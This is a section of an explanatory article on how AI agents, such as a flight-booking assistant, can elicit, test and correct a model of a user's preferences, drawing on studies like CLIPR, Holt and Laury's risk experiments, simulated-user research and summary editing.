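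An agent can also allow for the possibility that the traveller's limit has changed. Before each trip, it might assume a 10% chance of a change, with all five values then equally likely. A 5-hour limit to which it had given a probability of 0.1% then gets about 2%, so a few surprising answers are enough to make it plausible. The agent should also ask whether a surprising answer applies "just for this trip, or from now on", so that if she wants a shorter layover once because of a bad knee, it doesn't keep booking shorter layovers for years.

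### Turning conversation into rules

*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes CLIPR, which combines questions beforehand with feedback afterwards. A language model looks at examples of the decisions it will make, asks the user about preferences that would affect them, and writes her answers as a short list of rules. In a kitchen, these might include "Always serve drinks cold" and "Avoid caffeinated drinks after lunch". After each decision, the user accepts it or names the one she wanted.

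CLIPR periodically compares its recent accuracy with its past record instead of rewriting its rules after every correction. If accuracy has dropped unusually far, the model assesses whether the rules caused the drop and may generate another question for the user. CLIPR adopts a revised rule only if the new list does at least as well as the old one on the decisions the user has judged since the last revision. One careless answer is therefore unlikely to ruin a good set of rules. When simulated users deliberately gave misleading answers, CLIPR accepted only 8 of the 33 revisions the model proposed.

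With simulated users, CLIPR was the most accurate method on all three sets of tasks, although its lead on one was only half a percentage point (83.3% against 82.8%). It also made up to 96% fewer language model calls than CIPHER. Hyk and Saisubramanian then tested it with 30 people aged 18 to 30, who answered up to five questions about their kitchen preferences.

| Method | Familiar kinds of decision | New kinds of decision |
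|---|---|---|
| CLIPR | 84.0% | 87.3% |
| GATE, which keeps the conversation itself as the user model | 69.5% | 85.3% |
| CIPHER | 61.4% | 80.5% |

Participants found that CLIPR took less effort than the other two methods, and 29 of 30 agreed that its rules described their preferences accurately. CLIPR's lead over GATE on new kinds of decision was too small to be reliable. The rules worked well even for some decisions outside the kitchen, but Hyk and Saisubramanian had designed those decisions to depend on the same preferences, so the result doesn't show that a rule about layovers would work for decisions about savings.

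CLIPR would need changes before it could book flights. In the simulations, it checked its accuracy after every 10 or 25 decisions, and a person who takes six trips a year would take 20 months to make ten decisions. It checks for a drop in accuracy, so it may not detect rules that have been equally wrong from the start. It also assumes that preferences stay the same. If a traveller accepted 3-hour layovers on ten trips and then hurt her knee, a new rule limiting layovers to 90 minutes would fail on all ten of the old decisions, and CLIPR would reject it. An agent could avoid this by asking her whether the change is permanent and, if so, leaving the earlier trips out of the check.

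## Checking the user model against real decisions

CLIPR can test a new rule against decisions the user has already judged, but an agent that has just asked its first questions has no such record. It still has to judge whether its user model is good enough to act on, and that depends on the decision. If the agent knows only that a traveller worries about missing connections, it can rule out a 45-minute layover but can't choose between two hours and three.

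The agent's confidence also has to match how often it is right. In the earlier example, an agent that is 95% sure which of two flights a user prefers, with a $40 loss if it books the wrong one, will book without asking. If it is right only 75% of the time, the average loss is $10. Asking a question that users answer correctly 90% of the time would then save $6 on average. A company can check this by grouping past bookings by the agent's confidence. Users should have preferred about 95% of the flights that the agent was 95% sure of.

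### Testing the answers

Before there are any bookings to check, an agent can repeat a question to see how much of the answer is noise. Holt and Laury's subjects filled in the basic price list at the start of the session and again at the end. Almost half made the same number of safe choices both times, about as many changed by one, and very few changed by more. But the economist Glenn Harrison and colleagues pointed out in a 2005 comment on the experiment that people may repeat an answer because they feel obliged to be consistent. Waiting longer makes it harder for people to repeat their answers from memory. Over months or years, self-ratings proved far more reliable than choice tasks.

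A company can estimate how often users answer wrongly by asking them the same question twice. If users answer a two-option question wrongly with probability e, and their errors are independent, their two answers will differ with probability 2e(1−e). If the answers differ in 18% of cases, this implies that 10% of answers are wrong, while a 42% difference rate implies 30%.

Repeating a question won't reveal an error that goes the same way each time. American investors in the robo-advisor study that Zhang discussed chose the largest loss they could tolerate in a year from a list. When the largest option, a 40% loss, came last, 28% chose it, compared with 39% when it came first. Order made no difference to answers to factual questions, such as those about age. To catch this kind of error, the agent should reverse the options when it repeats a question.

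Another test is to include an option that is plainly worse, such as the same flight for $60 more. The last row of Holt and Laury's list does this by offering two certain sums. Only two people ever chose the smaller one, both when the prizes were hypothetical, yet 28 of the 212 subjects switched back to the safer gamble at least once on their first list. Even three questions with a plainly worse option would catch only about half of the users who flip a coin 40% of the time. The test is therefore more useful for comparing question formats across many users than for judging one person.

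It also works only if the agent doesn't recommend anything, because a user who picks the worse flight may have been paying attention but trusted the agent. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. The chatbot was just as influential when people believed a bank had provided it and knew the bank had an interest in their choice.

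To check whether the user understands the itineraries, the agent could ask, "If I book the short layover, about how many trips in ten would arrive late?" If the user says "none", the agent should reword the itineraries and ask again, because it may have described them badly. A correct answer doesn't guarantee a good choice. Bernheim and colleagues found that people who understand the payoffs can still choose wrongly.

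### Predicting choices kept out of the questioning

An agent can draw the wrong conclusions from a user's answers even when she is consistent and understands every question. The agent can check for this by predicting choices it didn't use to build the model, as Li and colleagues did when they tested GATE. If it has only a few answers, it can fit the model to all but one, predict the one left out, and repeat this for each answer. Once the user starts booking, the agent can record its prediction before she sees the options.

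The result has to be compared with how well a model predicts without knowing anything about the user. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, a language model in that position still predicted 65% of choices between gambles. If an agent correctly predicts eight of a user's ten choices, that isn't enough to show that the questions helped, because a method with a 65% chance of getting each choice right would do at least as well 26% of the time. The company has to combine results from many users, and also check for poor predictions for people with unusual tastes, which a good average can hide.

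The choices used to test the user model should also resemble the agent's real work. If the agent books flights, the test should use choices between flights rather than more gambles.

### Hypothetical and paid gambles

The hardest test for a user model is predicting what people do when something is at stake. Holt and Laury's subjects first filled in the basic price list for real money. Many then answered it twice more with prizes 20 times as large, first hypothetically and then for cash. To play for the large cash prizes, they had to give up their winnings from the basic list, and nobody refused. Smaller groups faced prizes 50 and 90 times as large.

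Critics objected that people always saw the large cash prizes after the other lists. So in Holt and Laury's second experiment, published in 2005, each of the 168 students filled in only one version. The table gives the average number of safe choices in both experiments.

| Experiment and prizes | Hypothetical | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| First, basic | not tested | 5.2 |
| First, 20 times as large | 4.9 | 6.0 |
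| First, 50 times as large | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| First, 90 times as large | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| Second, basic | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Second, 20 times as large | 5.7 | 6.7 |

Larger prizes made people more cautious only when the money was real. In the first experiment, 93 people made the choices for both hypothetical and real money with prizes 20 times as large. Of these, 44 were more cautious with real money, 42 made the same number of safe choices and 7 were less cautious. At the highest stakes, 6 of the 18 subjects took the riskier gamble only in the last row, where it paid $346.50 for certain. In every other row, it carried some chance of paying just $9.

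Suppose a user makes five safe choices in a setup dialogue but would make seven with large sums at stake. Using the midpoints of the intervals, the agent records an r of 0.28 instead of 0.83. It then values an even chance of $350 or $70 at about $195, although the gamble is worth only about $165 to her, so it turns down a sure $180 that she would have taken.

Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that an agent's set-up questions would presumably be unpaid, which makes them less valid than laboratory tasks. People are also bolder with small amounts of real money than with large ones, so asking about smaller sums wouldn't help. An agent investing a large sum should therefore assume that its user is probably more cautious than her set-up answers suggest, and ask her again about the actual investment.

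Paying people according to their answers seems to matter much less for everyday amounts. In *On the (Ir)Relevance of Monetary Incentives in Risk Preference Elicitation Experiments*, Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues (2020) gave four common tasks to 1,727 private investors, professional investors and students. Some received only a fixed fee, while others could also win money depending on their choices. Payment made no systematic difference in 10 of 12 comparisons. Both exceptions were on Holt and Laury's list, where paid students and professionals were slightly more cautious. People who received only the fee were no more likely to give up or contradict themselves. But the largest prize was €60 for investors and €15 for students, so the experiment doesn't contradict the results for large sums.

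### Whether short questions have the same problem

A shorter question won't necessarily produce a more realistic answer. Holt and Laury conclude from experiments with gambles that people can't imagine how they would act with a lot at stake. A traveller asked in March how she would feel about missing a connection in August has a similar difficulty, however plain the wording. No experiment seems to have measured the gap between imagined and real reactions for short follow-up questions, so an agent shouldn't assume that it is absent or as large as it is for gambles.

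The timing of the question probably matters more than its length. When two itineraries are on the screen and the agent will buy the one the user picks, "Which should I book?" is a real choice. If she chooses badly, she will spend the six extra hours in an airport, so she has the kind of incentive that economists create with cash. The general risk question offers no such incentive, which may be one reason it predicts paid choices only weakly.

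Real decisions can also be a misleading check if the agent has influenced them. In the experiment with Chinese investors that Zhang discussed, the order of the answer options changed both people's risk scores and what they invested in. A robo-advisor could therefore find that its customers' portfolios match their answers even though the order of the options influenced both. Bookings that users made themselves are better evidence. An agent could also sometimes show several flights in random order, without a recommendation, and check whether the user picks the one it predicted.

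### Testing on simulated users

A company can test an agent on thousands of simulated users without recruiting anyone, and the evidence for several of the systems described earlier, including GUIDE, comes mostly or entirely from such tests. To find out how realistic simulated users are, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight, to 451 people and to 31 language models playing the customer (*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*). The same agent, built on GPT-5.2, served all of them.

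The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most of the general-purpose models that played customers were easier for the agent to serve than people were. About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and people gave less information at a time. In one task, returning an air purifier, the human customer couldn't identify the order and needed eight turns, while GPT-4o needed three.

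People were also less forgiving than the simulated user. When the agent found the wrong reservation in one task, the human customer replied "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it. GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised and told the agent to add three bags to a booking that didn't match the trip. A simulated user who accepts mistakes like this could make a poor user model look accurate.

Simulated customers expressed uncertainty either too often or too rarely. GPT-4o did so in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate of 7.3%, while UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, did so in only 3%. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to hesitate, reveal information gradually and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but also more uncertain than people and less emotional than before. Its similarity to people fell from 71 to 65 out of 100, on a scale where people score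 about 93 when compared with each other.

The choice of simulator can also change an agent's results. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that the same shopping agent succeeded 67% of the time with one model as the customer and 76% with another. On 18 tasks selected to vary in difficulty, the agent succeeded half the time on average with simulated customers and 45% of the time with Americans. These averages were close, but the gaps were larger within groups of tasks. The agent succeeded with 31% of people on tasks where it had always failed in simulation, and with only 39% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time. Chance explains some of this, because each task had only five simulated runs, and an agent with a 20% chance of success on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time.

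The agent succeeded with 51% of speakers of Standard American English and 39% of speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulated results were also less accurate for the second group. If the same is true of preference questions, a company that tests only in simulation may not notice which users its agent misunderstands.

In both studies, people followed instructions about what to want, so neither measured how people answer questions about their own preferences. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) came closer. They gave two models demographic information about people in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing, and asked the models to predict those people's choices between gambles. Both models predicted more risk-averse choices than the people made. An agent tuned on similarly risk-averse simulated travellers might learn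 to book longer layovers than its customers want.

### Why simulated users can't show overload

A language model can make mistakes, but it doesn't get bored or impatient with a price list, so its mistakes don't show how many a tired traveller would make. If simulated users answer without errors, Holt and Laury's list can sort them into ten groups, while one question about layovers can sort them into only two. The list would therefore look better in the simulation, which leaves out the mistakes tired people make on long lists, the main reason to prefer the short question.

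A developer can program the simulated user to make more errors as the questions continue, but the result will depend on the assumed rate of increase. If an agent is 80% sure which of two flights a user prefers, a single answer helps only if it is more than 80% likely to be correct. When the error rate starts at 5% and rises by five percentage points with each question, only the first three answers are accurate enough, compared with the first eight when it rises by two points. The developer has to test people to learn which rate of increase is realistic.

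Zhou and colleagues still consider simulation useful for fast, repeatable comparisons. They recommend having people complete a smaller set of the same tasks, including easy and hard ones, and reporting whether the agents rank in the same order. To detect overload, such a test should also randomly vary the number and difficulty of the questions and record who gives up.

### People and AI financial advisers

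Investment advice is one of the few areas where researchers have tested a language model's preference questions on people. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, gave participants investor profiles to act out. A language model first asked about their preferences, such as whether they liked volatile or steady stocks, and then discussed particular investments with them.

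Because the researchers had assigned the profiles, they could check what the model learned. It identified the preferences with 70% accuracy, compared with 85% for a human expert, but its accuracy was only 53% for the profile of an investor who liked taking risks. Participants couldn't tell good advisers from bad ones, so a company can't rely on customer satisfaction to reveal such errors. With assigned profiles, participants also didn't have to work out how much risk they wanted to take with their own savings, which real customers must do.

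The University of Zurich's *LLM's in Risk Profiling* (2025) describes a comparison of ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard with professional bankers, using ten written client cases. This tests how a model classifies clients from a written description of their situation and preferences. An agent would first have to obtain that description.

No published experiment appears to compare gamble tasks directly with short follow-up questions in ordinary language. Researchers could recruit people who are about to book a trip and randomly give them a price-list gamble task, a few questions about layovers, or no questions. The agent would predict which flight each person would choose, and the researchers would compare its predictions with the flights people bought with their own money. They would also have to count the people who gave up, because a method can look accurate if only the most patient users finish.

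### Letting users correct a written summary

An agent can also show the user what it has concluded about her and let her correct it. A value of r is hard to correct, but most people can say whether "You'll pay $50 more to avoid a short layover" is true. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) tested such corrections with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films.

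A language model listed reasons for choosing various options and condensed them into ten dimensions, such as emotional depth and humour for films. The user model gave each person a weight for each dimension. Participants made 20 choices, each between two options. After each choice, one group saw three statements about what the choice suggested and could keep or remove each one. A second group could instead move each statement along a five-level scale, which for films ran from "skip" to "love". A third group only made choices.

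To combine choices and edits, the method finds the weights θ that minimise

misfit to the choices + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖².

The first term is larger when the weights explain the person's choices badly. The second penalizes extreme weights. In the third, θ̄ stands for the weights that the person's edits imply, and μ sets how much the edits count. If μ is zero, the model uses only the choices.

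Wojtowicz and colleagues measured how well the model predicted choices it hadn't used, with and without the edits. They also asked people which of the two summaries they preferred. In the last column, a positive number means people preferred the summary based on their edits.

| Task and form of editing | Change in accuracy, percentage points | Preference for the edited summary |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, keep or remove | +4.5 | +0.47 |
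| Dilemmas, five levels | +2.3 | +0.64 |
| Films, keep or remove | −0.7 | +1.07 |
| Films, five levels | +2.6 | +1.37 |

Edits improved the predictions in three of the four cases. They helped most when the model had only a few choices to learn from, so they suit an agent that can ask only a few questions. For the dilemmas, predictions were best when edits had less weight than in the version people used, so an agent shouldn't let one edit override a series of choices.

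The exception shows why people's approval of a summary is weak evidence that it predicts their choices. People who kept or removed statements about films clearly preferred the edited summary, although it predicted their choices no better. They may have liked it because it repeated what they had just agreed to.

Suppose 80% of the statements in an agent's summaries are true, and users approve 95% of the true ones and 70% of the false ones. If a user approves a statement, the probability that it is true rises only from 80% to 84%. If she rejects it, the probability that it is false rises from 20% to 60%. The agent should therefore give much more weight to rejections, and follow them up with a question. A company could estimate the real approval rates by asking volunteers to check summaries that include a few statements from another person's summary, and counting how many of those statements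 they remove.

Letting the user rate each statement in the summary on a five-level scale may also help, because she can then say that a statement is roughly right but too strong, which she can't do by keeping or removing it. The agent can also show what a statement would mean for a booking, such as "For your next trip, I'd pay $50 more to give you three hours in Frankfurt instead of one." A traveller who would accept "You're careful about connections" without much thought may object to paying $50 for a longer layover.
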